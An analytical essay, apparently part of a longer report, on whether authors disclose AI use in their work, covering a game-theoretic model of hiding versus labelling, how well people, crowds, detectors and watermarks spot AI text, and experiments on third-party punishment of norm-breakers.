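Even readers who knew that authors had a reason to hide AI use couldn't conclude that an unlabelled novel involved AI. Suppose that AI had a part in 30% of the novels in a genre, that none of them is labelled, and that readers value an AI-assisted novel at 80% of a human one. An unlabelled novel is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 to them, and a labelled one 0.80. An author who used AI gains 0.14 by leaving off the label, while novels written without AI lose 6% of their value to readers. The gain from hiding shrinks as AI use spreads. If 90% of the novels involved AI, an unlabelled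 one would be worth 0.82, and hiding would gain her only 0.02.

Real audiences are less suspicious than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested it in a laboratory game in which a sender with private information could reveal it or keep quiet, and a receiver had to act on what she heard. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silent senders unless they got repeated feedback about what the silence had concealed. On average, senders correctly guessed how receivers would react, and those guesses strongly predicted how much they withheld. Jin and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that unravelling requires consumers to hold correct beliefs about what they haven't heard.

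Someone who reads an unlabelled novel seldom finds out how the author wrote it, so she doesn't get the feedback that made the players suspicious. In the warehouse experiment, too, people who heard nothing about AI took the letter as ordinary work and trusted the director more than those who heard the truth did.

In some settings, readers already doubt work that carries no disclosure. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon as a marketplace where readers can suspect any title, because nothing verifies who wrote it. It cites research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people penalise AI-written text when they believe they are reading a mix of AI-generated and human-written text. The same doubt seems to affect scientific abstracts. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of abstracts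 without a disclosure speculated about who or what had written them. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the text seem more trustworthy.

The benefit would depend on how much the author used AI, though. Readers in that experiment rated human-written, AI-edited abstracts highest for clarity and fully AI-written ones lowest for quality and trust. When readers are suspicious, authors who used AI lightly therefore have something to gain from disclosing it, while those who had AI write the whole text do not. Unravelling could be only partial, stopping well before it reaches the AI-led writing that readers most want to know about.

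### Working out when hiding pays

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, set out the choice between labelling and risking exposure for creators on a platform such as YouTube. Their model uses five quantities:

- *v* is the value of the AI-assisted work to an audience that doesn't know about the AI. A comparable human-made work has a value of 1.
- *f* is the share of that value that the work keeps once it carries an AI label. If the label costs the creator 20%, *f* is 0.8.
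- β is the chance that someone detects hidden AI use.
- *k* is the share of the remaining value that survives exposure, when the audience learns that the creator concealed the AI as well as used it.
- *p* is a formal penalty for hiding, such as a fine or a loss of advertising income.

A creator who discloses gets *fv*. If she hides, nobody notices with probability 1 − β, and she gets the full *v*. With probability β somebody does notice. The audience then marks the work down once for the AI and again for the concealment, which leaves *fkv*, and she also pays *p*. Her expected payoff from hiding is

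(1 − β)*v* + β(*fkv* − *p*).

In the full model the platform takes a commission and the creator pays for producing the work, but both are the same whether she discloses or hides, so they drop out. She discloses when

*fv* ≥ (1 − β)*v* + β*fkv* − β*p*.

Moving the term with *f* to the left gives *fv*(1 − β*k*) ≥ (1 − β)*v* − β*p*, and dividing by *v*(1 − β*k*) gives the threshold:

*f* ≥ [(1 − β)*v* − β*p*] / [*v*(1 − β*k*)].

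Ann, the novelist from the earlier examples, has an AI-assisted book that would be worth 1 to readers who thought she had written it alone. Let β be 0.6, *k* be 0.8 and *p* be zero. If a label lowers the book's value by 20%, disclosing gives her 0.80 and hiding gives her 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.784, so she does slightly better by disclosing. If a label lowers it by 30%, disclosing gives her 0.70 and hiding about 0.74, so she hides. The first row of the table shows the loss at which she would switch from disclosing to hiding. The other rows change one or two numbers at a time, and every row keeps *v* at 1.

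| Chance of detection, β | Share kept after exposure, *k* | Formal penalty, *p* | Lowest *f* at which disclosing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Wu and colleagues use illustrative values of 0.6 and 0.8 for β and *k* in their figures, and nobody has measured *k* in money. In their model, β is the accuracy of a platform's detector on both AI and human work. They assume it is above one half, below which a detector would do worse than a coin toss. Where enforcement depends on readers and rivals noticing something odd, the chance of detection could be far lower, but the same comparison still applies.

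With a detection chance of 0.3 and no formal penalty, only creators who lose less than 8% from a label would disclose. A formal penalty equal to 30% of the work's value lowers the threshold at β = 0.6 from 0.77 to 0.42, almost as low as it would be if the audience abandoned the exposed work completely.

The last two rows show the limit of what an audience can do to a single work. If exposure destroys all of its value, *k* is zero, and with no formal penalty the threshold is 1 − β. A boycott can't cost an author more than the book would have earned. If readers detect one hidden use in ten and boycott every exposed book completely, hiding still pays for any author who would lose more than 10% from a label.

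When *p* is zero, social pressure is the only sanction and the quality of the work drops out of the formula, so better AI doesn't by itself make hiding more or less attractive. Better AI does weaken a fixed penalty, which becomes small relative to what the work earns. If AI-assisted work were worth twice as much as human-made work, the penalty of 0.3 would lower the threshold at β = 0.6 only to 0.60.

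### Who hides

The model also allows creators to avoid AI altogether, which changes who hides its use. Suppose that the platform takes 30%, that a human-made work costs 0.5 to produce, as in the paper's figures, that AI halves that cost, and that audiences vary evenly from *f* = 0 to *f* = 1, with *v* still at 1, β at 0.6, *k* at 0.8 and *p* at zero. Creators whose audiences would keep less than about 51% of the value of a labelled work don't use AI, because even hidden use is too risky for them. Those above 77% use it and disclose it. The creators in between, about a quarter of the total, do best by hiding it. So in this model, creators who hide AI use typically have audiences that dislike AI moderately.

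In this example, a formal penalty of about 11% of the work's value is enough to end hiding. Roughly half of the creators who had been hiding their AI use would then disclose it, and the rest would go back to working without AI. But in the model, platforms have little reason to keep such a penalty as AI improves. Wu and colleagues found that the penalty that earns a platform the most is high when AI work is mediocre and falls to zero when it is very good, because exposing popular work as AI-made reduces the attention that earns the platform its commission. Creators as a group earn less when the platform requires disclosure.

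Two of the model's assumptions matter for informal norms. The first is that human creators whom the detector wrongly flags can clear their names without losing anything, which real authors may not manage. The second is that audiences accept unlabelled work at full value. If readers valued all unlabelled work a tenth less, the threshold in the first row of the table would fall from 0.77 to 0.69. General suspicion therefore helps enforce disclosure, but it also penalizes people who used no AI.

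### What a career adds

An author with more books to write can lose much more than the value of one. If readers stop buying her work or her publisher drops her, she loses future income *L*. The formula treats *L* the same way as the formal penalty, so social pressure can have the same effect as a fine. In the second row of the table, where β is 0.3, an author whose label costs 20% would hide. The prospect of losing future income equal to about a third of one book's value would be enough to make her disclose.

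The effect grows if she plans to use AI repeatedly. Suppose Ann writes ten books with AI, each with the same chance β of exposure, and the first exposure wipes out her income from that book and all later ones. If β is 0.3 and she hides every time, she can expect to earn about 2.3 books' worth. If she discloses every time, she earns 10*f*. Disclosing pays better if a labelled book keeps more than about 23% of its value, compared with 70% if she writes only one book. At β = 0.1, the threshold falls from 90% to 59%.

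This is the best case for informal enforcement, and it depends on three conditions. Readers have to remember the exposure and connect it with her next book, which they can't do if she switches to a new pen name. The punishment has to last, but exposure doesn't always drive an audience away. Hank Green, for example, kept many supporters. She also has to care about income that may be years away. An established novelist meets most of these conditions and someone who uploads generated books under dozens of names meets none, so social pressure should work best on authors who already have a reputation.

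Disclosing AI use in one book can also hurt an author's later books. If readers learn that Ann used AI for her second novel, they may assume that she used it for the third, which she wrote without it. She then loses more by labeling the second novel than the 10*f* calculation includes, and hiding looks better again.

### Reading the measured losses through the model

The measured losses may not carry over directly to the model, but if they did, a 20% drop would mean an *f* of 0.80. The comparison below uses the thresholds of 0.77 and 0.92 from the first two rows of the earlier table, where only audiences enforce the norm and exposure removes a fifth of what is left.

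| Setting | Measured loss | *f* | If β = 0.6 | If β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of creative writing | 6.2% | 0.94 | disclose | disclose |
| Likes on TikTok | 7–8% | 0.92–0.93 | disclose | about even |
| Clients' trust in designers | 20% | 0.80 | disclose | hide |
| Funds raised on Kickstarter | 39.8% | 0.60 | hide | hide |

Only the Kickstarter row measures money. The others measure opinions or likes, and nobody knows how much those affect income. Trust does seem to affect spending in some settings. Prajod and Cools interviewed the news readers in their study and found that trust was the main factor in whether they would subscribe. An average loss of 6% in ratings could reduce a novelist's sales by much more than 6% if buyers choose one book from hundreds and hers drops just below a rival's.

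Percentage losses on a rating scale also depend on where the scale starts. In the warehouse experiment, trust in the director fell from 2.81 to 2.38, which is a 15% loss measured from zero. If the lowest possible answer was 1, meaning no trust at all, he lost 0.43 of the 1.81 points he had above the bottom, or 24%. The first calculation gives an *f* of 0.85, above the threshold of 0.77, and the second gives 0.76, below it.

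Averages also hide differences between audiences. A creator whose followers reject any use of AI has an *f* close to zero, whatever the typical TikTok user thinks, while someone who posts code for other programmers may have an *f* close to 1. Schilke and Reimann point out that their participants were judging people they hardly knew. Long-standing readers might forgive an admission more easily than strangers do, or feel more let down by it, and experiments with strangers can't show which.

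## How undisclosed AI content is detected, and how often people are wrongly accused

A creator deciding whether to hide AI use has to guess how likely someone is to notice, which is β in the formula above. Someone may notice because the work sounds like a chatbot, because a group of people debated the evidence, because detection software flags it, or because the file carries a mark recording its origin. Each of these four methods misses some hidden AI use and wrongly flags some human work. A method's recall is the share of AI work it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of human work it flags.

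### One person's judgement

Readers judging alone go mostly by style, and most aren't very good at spotting AI writing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied applications to an American master's programme that forbids AI. Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays for how likely AI was to have written them. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. The researchers used a commercial detector, GPTZero, to classify the essays as AI or human.

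Even weak suspicion had consequences. The admissions office ran no detection software and didn't systematically look for violations. Yet in 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points compared with applicants whose files were otherwise similar. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.3 such essays on average, which lowered their chance by about 3.5 points. Nobody accused them, so they had no opportunity to respond. Applicants who wrote their own essays but sounded like a chatbot were presumably also less likely to be admitted.

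Regular chatbot use seems to make people much better at detecting AI text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a group of five people who used chatbots daily made one error on 300 articles. It also cites a Japanese web survey whose participants recognised only 31.5% of human-written texts as human. Creators can avoid detection by cutting phrases that people associate with chatbots, while people who naturally use those phrases may be wrongly accused.

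### A crowd's judgement

The best evidence on crowds comes from r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members decide together whether a photo, video, artwork or audio clip is real. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) uses a forum feature that provides the true answer, which researchers rarely have. A member who already knows where an item came from can post it as a challenge and send the answer privately to a bot. Nobody may reveal the answer in the comments, and anyone who calls an item AI must explain why. After 12 hours the bot posts a score from 0 (everyone thinks the item is real) to 1 (everyone thinks it is AI), along with the answer if the member has supplied it. Elmas counted a score above 0.5 as a verdict of AI.

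The data run from May 2025, when the forum's bot launched, to April 2026. Members posted 898 challenges in that time, and 285 of them had both a score and a true answer.

| | Crowd said AI | Crowd said real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 95 | 24 | 119 |
| Real | 55 | 111 | 166 |

The crowd was right about 206 of the 285 items, or 72.3%. It caught 80% of the AI items and wrongly flagged 33% of the real ones. Individual commenters who gave reasons were right 66% of the time, and Elmas cites an online game in which some 12,500 people judging images alone were right 62% of the time. Discussion therefore helps somewhat, though it may need several people who give reasons. When at least four commenters gave reasons, the majority of them was right 85% of the time, but there were only 27 such posts. When three did, the majority was right on 9 of 20 posts.

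About 70% of the reasoned comments pointed to something in the item itself, such as strange hands. Only 4% traced the item to its source, for instance with a reverse image search, making this one of the rarest kinds of evidence. About a third of these commenters concluded that the item was AI, compared with just over half of all those who gave reasons. The rule against giving away answers probably discouraged people from looking for the source.

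False alarms also became more common as members grew more suspicious of everything. The odds that the crowd would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. The odds that it would catch an AI item rose at a similar pace, so overall accuracy didn't fall significantly.

The forum's members deliberately choose hard challenges, so crowds should do better on ordinary posts. Only 37% of challengers supplied an answer, and those who did may have been the most confident. But elsewhere online, few people who accuse an author have to give a reason or wait 12 hours for a verdict.

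### How many accusations are wrong

The share of accusations that are wrong depends on the error rates and on how common hidden AI use is. On the forum, 42% of the scored items were AI-generated, and the crowd was right about 95 of the 150 it judged to be AI-generated. If 200 of 1,000 works hid AI use, a crowd with the same error rates would correctly accuse 160 of them and wrongly accuse 265 of the other 800, so 62% of its accusations would be wrong. If only 10 of 1,000 works hid AI use, it would make 8 correct accusations and 328 wrong ones.

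One in five is a guess, but a reasonable one for some settings. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Visitors wouldn't expect to be told about all of it, so the share that counts as hidden is smaller.

### Detection software

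Early detectors measured how predictable a text was, since language models tend to choose likely words. People writing in a second language often do the same. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors in which one flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-generated. Some free tools still have this problem. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

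The leading commercial detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text. Pangram, which many publishers use, trains on human texts paired with AI texts that closely match them. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human passages written before ChatGPT's release, and on AI passages of similar length. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. All three caught nearly everything AI wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10 to 18% of passages in which AI imitated a particular author.

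Creators can also run AI text through a "humanizer", software that rewrites it to avoid detection. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had AI rewrite 642 research abstracts, then ran the results through a humanizer. The table combines their findings with those of Isley and colleagues, who ran both detectors on application essays submitted before ChatGPT could have contributed much to them.

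| Test | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Isley and colleagues: human essays labelled "AI" | 0–0.1% | 0.3–0.4% |
| Isley and colleagues: human essays labelled "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 1.0–1.6% |
| Epoch AI: simple AI text missed | 0% | 1% |
| Epoch AI: AI imitations of an author missed | 10% | 11% |
| Karr and colleagues: AI text missed after a humanizer | 97–99% | 96% |

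The linguist Emily Bender (2026) distrusts results like these in *Pangram is not an oracle*. Pangram's maker reports no false alarms on 25,996 student essays, but she argues that a perfect score usually means the test is flawed, for example because the software had trained on the same texts. Such overlap could also have affected Epoch AI's test, since its human passages were already online. It is a much less likely explanation for the application essays, which applicants had sent privately to one university. Those essays are the best evidence that false alarms are rare, although zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

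This repeats the earlier calculation, with 200 of 1,000 works hiding AI use. The Pangram rows combine its highest false-alarm rates on the application essays with Epoch AI's miss rates for imitations. The last Pangram row instead uses the miss rate for text run through a humanizer. The results are only rough because the rates come from different tests.

| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | Right accusations | Wrong accusations |
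|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd on r/RealOrAI | 80% | 33% | 160 | 265 |
| Pangram, "AI" label only | 90% | 0.1% | 180 | 1 |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 94% | 2.8% | 188 | 22 |
| Pangram, "AI" label only, after a humanizer | 3% | 0.1% | 7 | 1 |

Treating Pangram's "mixed" label as proof of AI use makes a wrong accusation much more likely. If only 10 works in 1,000 hid AI use, accusing on "AI" labels alone would produce about 9 right accusations and 1 wrong one, but counting "mixed" as well would produce about 9 right and 28 wrong. Scanning many works by one person, such as all of an author's dozen books, also raises the risk. Among applicants from before ChatGPT, who had each submitted five essays, 6 to 12% had at least one essay that Pangram labelled "AI" or "mixed".

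These detection rates also affect whether creators are better off disclosing. If there is no formal penalty and, as assumed earlier, exposure removes a fifth of what is left after the loss from a label, a 90% chance of detection makes disclosure the better choice for anyone who would lose less than about 64% from a label. That covers every loss measured in the previous section. With a 3% chance of detection, almost anyone who would lose more than 1% is better off hiding. So if somebody runs it, detection software could support the norm quite well against creators who don't try to evade it, but hardly at all against those who do. The humanizer result may not last, since *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram largely withstood a different humanizer.

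General chatbots can now detect AI text too. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested chatbots on about 36,000 documents, asking who had written each one. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1, and flagged one of 9,687 human documents where Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, which had little to gain from this result. A check with GPT-6.1 Sol costs about three cents, so any suspicious reader can afford one. Gemini also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, and nobody can say for certain which tool was wrong.

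### Who gets flagged

The evidence on non-native speakers has improved since 2023 but still conflicts. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-alarm rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 comparison in which sixteen systems labelled essays by learners of English as AI more often. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native writers' Czech was less predictable on average than native writers', the reverse of the English pattern. The risk evidently depends on the language and on the tool, which an accused writer seldom chooses.

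Bender's larger concern is racism, because she sees publishing repeatedly asking Black authors to prove their credibility to impossible standards. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports a blogger's test in which the AI detector Pangram flagged none of 150 *Pan African Review* articles from before 2024. This suggests that the software doesn't mistake African English for AI, though 150 articles can't rule out an error rate of 1 or 2%. The test doesn't answer Bender's concern, since even an unbiased tool will harm mostly Black authors if people mostly use it to check their work.

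An accused writer also has little evidence to dispute. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) observes that a plagiarism checker can show the copied source, whereas an AI detector returns only a label and a score. Chatbots do give reasons and quote suspicious phrases, but those reasons are still based on style.

### Text that people and AI wrote together

Detectors are least dependable on text that mixes human and AI writing, which is probably what most authors who use AI produce. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes testing Pangram 4.1 on a French journal article that openly reproduces passages by ChatGPT. The detector rated the article 93% human, and it labelled some segments containing ChatGPT passages as human with high confidence. In another trial, unchanged sentences received a different label when the text around them changed.

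People also disagree about how much AI editing makes a text count as AI-written. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count a human text as AI prose after any AI edit, and in one of them the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram reports AI assistance only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers didn't score it on texts where a person had the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose.

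### Marks that record where a file came from

Provenance marks don't depend on style. C2PA credentials, designed by an industry coalition, are records attached to a file that show how it was made or edited. SynthID is a Google watermark that an image generator embeds in the picture itself, where software can detect it but people can't see it. A genuine mark is much better evidence than strange-looking hands.

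A missing mark, however, shows very little about whether AI was used. The schemes depend on the makers of AI tools adopting them, and Elmas notes that social platforms often strip a file's record when people share it. He also cites tests of a related technique, which identifies a generator from traces it leaves in its images. In these tests, attackers who knew how the system worked could remove or forge the traces in more than 80% of cases. Forgery could lead to false accusations, since a fake AI mark on a real photograph would look like proof. Credentials do little for prose, because copying a chatbot's text into a new document leaves the record behind.

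Bender thinks things would be different if AI generators had been required to watermark their output, with large penalties for anyone offering one that didn't. That would take a formal rule, because social pressure from readers can't put a watermark in an image that has already been made.

### Drafts and typing records

Accused writers often offer their drafts as proof. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) discusses an author whose agent dropped her even though she had shown the agent 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans. Many writers were outraged, but Friedman, a publishing expert, thinks such material proves little. A writer can give a chatbot all her notes and drafts and ask it to fix the plot or the pacing, and better notes make the result more useful. Someone who used AI heavily may therefore have just as many drafts as someone who didn't.

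Drafts support an author's claim to have written alone only to the extent that honest authors can produce them more often than dishonest ones. Suppose 90% of authors who wrote alone could produce a set of drafts, and 60% of those who hid AI use could. If an editor thought an author equally likely to belong to either group, seeing drafts should raise her confidence that the author wrote alone from 50% to only 60%. Drafts can be stronger evidence against an author, for instance if an early version contains obvious AI text. One Canadian publisher dropped a novelist after finding such evidence.

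Typing records have a similar weakness. 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report, describes new tools that log a writer's keystrokes and revisions or timestamp the text. Max Spero, who runs Pangram, says a user can retype a chatbot's output or fake the typing with software. An honest writer who moves between several documents and dictates notes on her phone may leave a less complete record than a careful cheat. Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, also objects to making writers prove that they are human.

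Karr and colleagues still recommend considering drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation alongside any detector score. Friedman also suggests asking writers how they used AI. A conversation about why a chapter changed is harder to fake than drafts or revision histories, but the editor's impression of it is again one person's judgement.

### From detected AI text to a broken duty

Even when a detector correctly identifies AI use, the author may not have had to disclose it. Amazon's rules, for example, don't require an author to disclose that AI polished her own draft. Karr and colleagues tested Pangram on abstracts from papers published in 2013–15. It flagged none of the originals, 64% of the versions AI had rewritten, and 97% of the abstracts AI wrote from the article. Suppose that of 1,000 works, AI secretly drafted 200, polished 300 in a way the rules allow, and played no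 part in the other 500. At those rates, Pangram would flag about 195 of the drafted works and 193 of the polished ones. If every flag led to an accusation of secret drafting, about half the accusations would be false, even though none would involve a work written without AI.

The AI rewriting in that test went beyond correcting grammar, so lighter polishing would probably trigger fewer flags. But the difficulty is general, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) argues.

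The person who used the AI may not be the named author. One novelist whose publisher cancelled her book says that an editor had made AI-assisted changes to an earlier edition. Software that analyses prose also can't detect the AI use that angered Hank Green's audience, because research with a chatbot need not leave any of its words in the script. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 detected AI ideas in 98% of texts that people had written in their own words, but those texts were stories based on a model's ideas, which is very different from using a chatbot to look for papers.

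## Why bystanders punish norm-breakers, and what punishment achieves

Enforcing a disclosure norm requires someone to act on hidden AI use after spotting it, and that person has usually lost little by it. Many people who post about a suspected chatbot novel never bought the book. Criticising the author takes time and may start a quarrel, so a purely self-interested bystander would do nothing. Economists call it third-party punishment when people punish an offender who didn't harm them, even though doing so leaves them worse off. People do this quite often in laboratory games. Whether it would help a disclosure norm depends on whom they punish and for what.

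### The third-party punishment game

The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher ran the standard version for *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), with 66 students in Zurich playing in groups of three:

1. Player A gets 100 points and can give player B, who has none, anything from 0 to 50 of them.
2. Player C gets 50 points and can spend them on reducing A's total. Each point C spends costs A three.
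3. The players exchange their points for money. They play only once and never learn who the others were.

C gained nothing by punishing, yet about 60% of the C players punished at each transfer below an equal split. When A gave nothing, C spent 14 points on average, which reduced A's payoff by 42. Giving nothing was still slightly more profitable for A, who ended up with 58 points instead of the 50 from an equal split.

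Victims punish more harshly than outsiders. In another experiment with 92 students, Fehr and Fischbacher compared B players who could punish their own A with B players who could punish only the A of a different group. For every 10 points that A held back, victims took away about 14 and outsiders about 6, so holding back left A better off only if the punisher was an outsider. This matters for disclosure because many of the people who comment on hidden AI use are outsiders.

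Bystanders also punish less when cheating looks normal. Fehr and Fischbacher let bystanders punish players of a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating always earned 10 extra points. A player who cheated a cooperative partner lost an average of 10.05 points to punishment, almost exactly what cheating had earned. When both players cheated, each lost an average of only 1.75 points. If readers come to think that most authors hide their AI use, they may well go easier on each one they catch, and enforcement would weaken as more people broke the norm.

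People are willing to punish norm-breakers in many societies, not only among Swiss students. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, tested 15 populations and found some willingness to punish in all of them, with more punishment as the split became more unequal. The amount of punishment varied widely, and populations that punished more were also more generous. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*. An online audience from many countries may therefore disagree about how severely to punish, even when it agrees on the rule.

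### Do people punish outside the laboratory?

Strangers seldom confront people who break norms in public. For *Norm enforcement in the city* (2012), Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis had actors break everyday norms in Athens' main subway station, and only a minority of passengers reacted. Their survey suggested that fear of retaliation was a main reason. In a later experiment with Bettina Rockenbach at a German railway station, people were more willing to withhold help from a litterer than to tell him off. Similarly, a reader who objects to hidden AI use can skip an author's next book without saying why. The author loses a sale but can't tell whether the reader objected to the AI or was bored.

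The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that the games show what people can be induced to do, but not that costly punishment keeps real groups cooperating. On his reading of the anthropological evidence, small societies mostly act together or rely on gossip, ridicule and ostracism, which place little burden on each person. This is a serious objection to treating the games as a model of village life, but a weaker one to informal enforcement of disclosure, because online audiences use gossip and ridicule.

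Eric Pedersen, William McAuliffe and Michael McCullough object that the experimenter gives C money and a way to punish, which suggests to C that punishing is expected. For *The Unresponsive Avenger* (2018), they ran five experiments without that prompt. People punished a stranger who insulted them and, to a lesser degree, one who insulted their friend. When the victim was another stranger, they felt somewhat angry but mostly did nothing. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, whom The Psychologist quotes on the cross-cultural study, was also wary of drawing strong conclusions from anonymous games, since everybody knew everybody in ancestral groups.

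If these critics are right, an author's own followers should enforce disclosure more reliably than the general public, because they have some claim to be victims and some feel they know the author personally. This fits the Hank Green dispute, where the people demanding an explanation were mostly his fans.

### How punishment keeps a group cooperating

The case for punishment depends on how it affects later behaviour, which economists study with public goods games. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran a well-known version in 2002, and Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation* outlines it for students. Each of four players gets 20 units and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among them. Players can then give up one unit to take three from another player.

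Suppose that each unit in the pool pays 0.4 units to every player, including the contributor. If all four players contribute their 20 units, each ends with 32. If one keeps his 20 while the others contribute theirs, he ends with 44 and they end with 24. He gains 12 by free-riding, and the others have to spend four units between them to wipe out that gain, but each would rather someone else paid.

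In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributions fell from round to round when players couldn't punish, and rose when they could. The groups kept changing so that nobody met the same player twice, so when a punisher reformed a free-rider, the benefit went to strangers. A reader who criticises an author she'll never read again is in a similar position.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for a way to get people to punish norm-breakers even at a loss to themselves. In his 1986 computer model, 20 players get chances to cheat. A player who cheats gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. Each of the others sees the cheating with probability *S*, which varies from one chance to the next. A player who sees it can give up 2 points to take 9 from the cheat. Players copy successful strategies. Because punishers only lose points by punishing, players stop doing it and the norm against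 cheating collapses. Axelrod then added a metanorm, a rule that players also punish anyone who sees cheating and lets it pass. In all five runs with the metanorm, the norm ended up firmly in place.

Axelrod had run the model for only 100 generations. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran it 1,000 times for a million generations, and in the long run the norm usually collapsed. If everybody punishes, an onlooker who ignores an offence loses 9 points for each player who notices. With 18 others who each notice with probability *S*, the average loss is 162*S* points, compared with 2 points for punishing. Ignoring the offence is therefore the better choice whenever *S* is below about 1.2%. Once the norm works, the only cheating left is the kind that almost nobody can see, so players who never punish go unpunished and spread until cheating is safe again.

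Galan and Izquierdo also cut the penalty for not punishing to a tenth, along with what players lost by imposing it. They thought this was more realistic because people complain about a latecomer but seldom about colleagues who let it pass. The norm then collapsed quickly. It lasted much better when they made cheating more tempting, because players cheated more often in view of others and those who failed to punish were more likely to get caught.

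Hidden AI use is hard to see, and it is even harder to see when a reader notices a suspicious passage and says nothing. A metanorm, under which people are punished for failing to punish norm-breakers, could still work on gatekeepers, because everyone can see that a magazine has kept a story or a publisher has kept an author. The magazine Granta faced this kind of pressure when it had to respond to allegations about a prize-winning story. People faulted it for not acting, although nobody had yet settled whether there was anything to act on.

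### When punishing does more harm than good

Higher contributions don't necessarily leave a group better off, because punishment costs both the punisher and the punished money. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested this with 7,100 participants in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They varied 14 features of the game, including group size, number of rounds and the price of punishing, and sampled 360 combinations. Their measure of welfare is 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everybody contributes everything, with the costs of punishing subtracted.

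The option to punish raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered average welfare from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second, preregistered round, welfare fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop that could just barely be due to chance. The effect varied widely across games. Punishment raised welfare from 0.56 to 0.80 in one cluster of games and lowered it from 0.78 to 0.44 in another.

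The best predictor of the effect of punishment was whether players could talk to one another. Other features mattered mostly in combination. For example, the benefit of a longer game depended on whether the group could communicate. Statistical models trained on the first round predicted the second better than laypeople or experts did. Confident predictions about whether public shaming will improve disclosure in a particular community are therefore probably guesses.

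Some punishment is wasted because people deliberately punish cooperators. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same public goods game in 16 places around the world for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some places, players punished generous contributors as well as free-riders, possibly in revenge for earlier punishment, and cooperation increased little. This antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak.

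Under a disclosure norm, an author who labels her work truthfully is a cooperator. Readers who attack her for the label are punishing someone who followed the norm, whatever their views on AI.

### What punishers get out of it

Punishing a norm-breaker can benefit the punisher if it impresses other people. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) argued in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* that someone who punishes selfishness shows that she is unlikely to be selfish herself. In their experiment, one participant could punish a selfish stranger. A second participant, who knew what the first had done, then decided how much money to entrust to her. That money was tripled, and the first participant chose how much to return.

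People entrusted 16 percentage points more of their money to punishers than to non-punishers. This trust was justified, since punishers returned 8 points more. When participants could also share money with a stranger, only 30% punished, compared with 41% when they couldn't. Punishing then hardly raised trust, while sharing raised it by 37 points.

Later work also suggests that punishing is a weaker way than helping to show one's value as a partner. In *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, participants spent more on both punishing and helping when a potential partner was watching, but the increase was larger for helping, and people preferred helpers as partners. In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024), people who helped without checking the cost looked more trustworthy, but those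 who punished without checking it did not. In the experiments for *Why we don’t always punish*, 82% of participants preferred a bystander who had compensated the victim.

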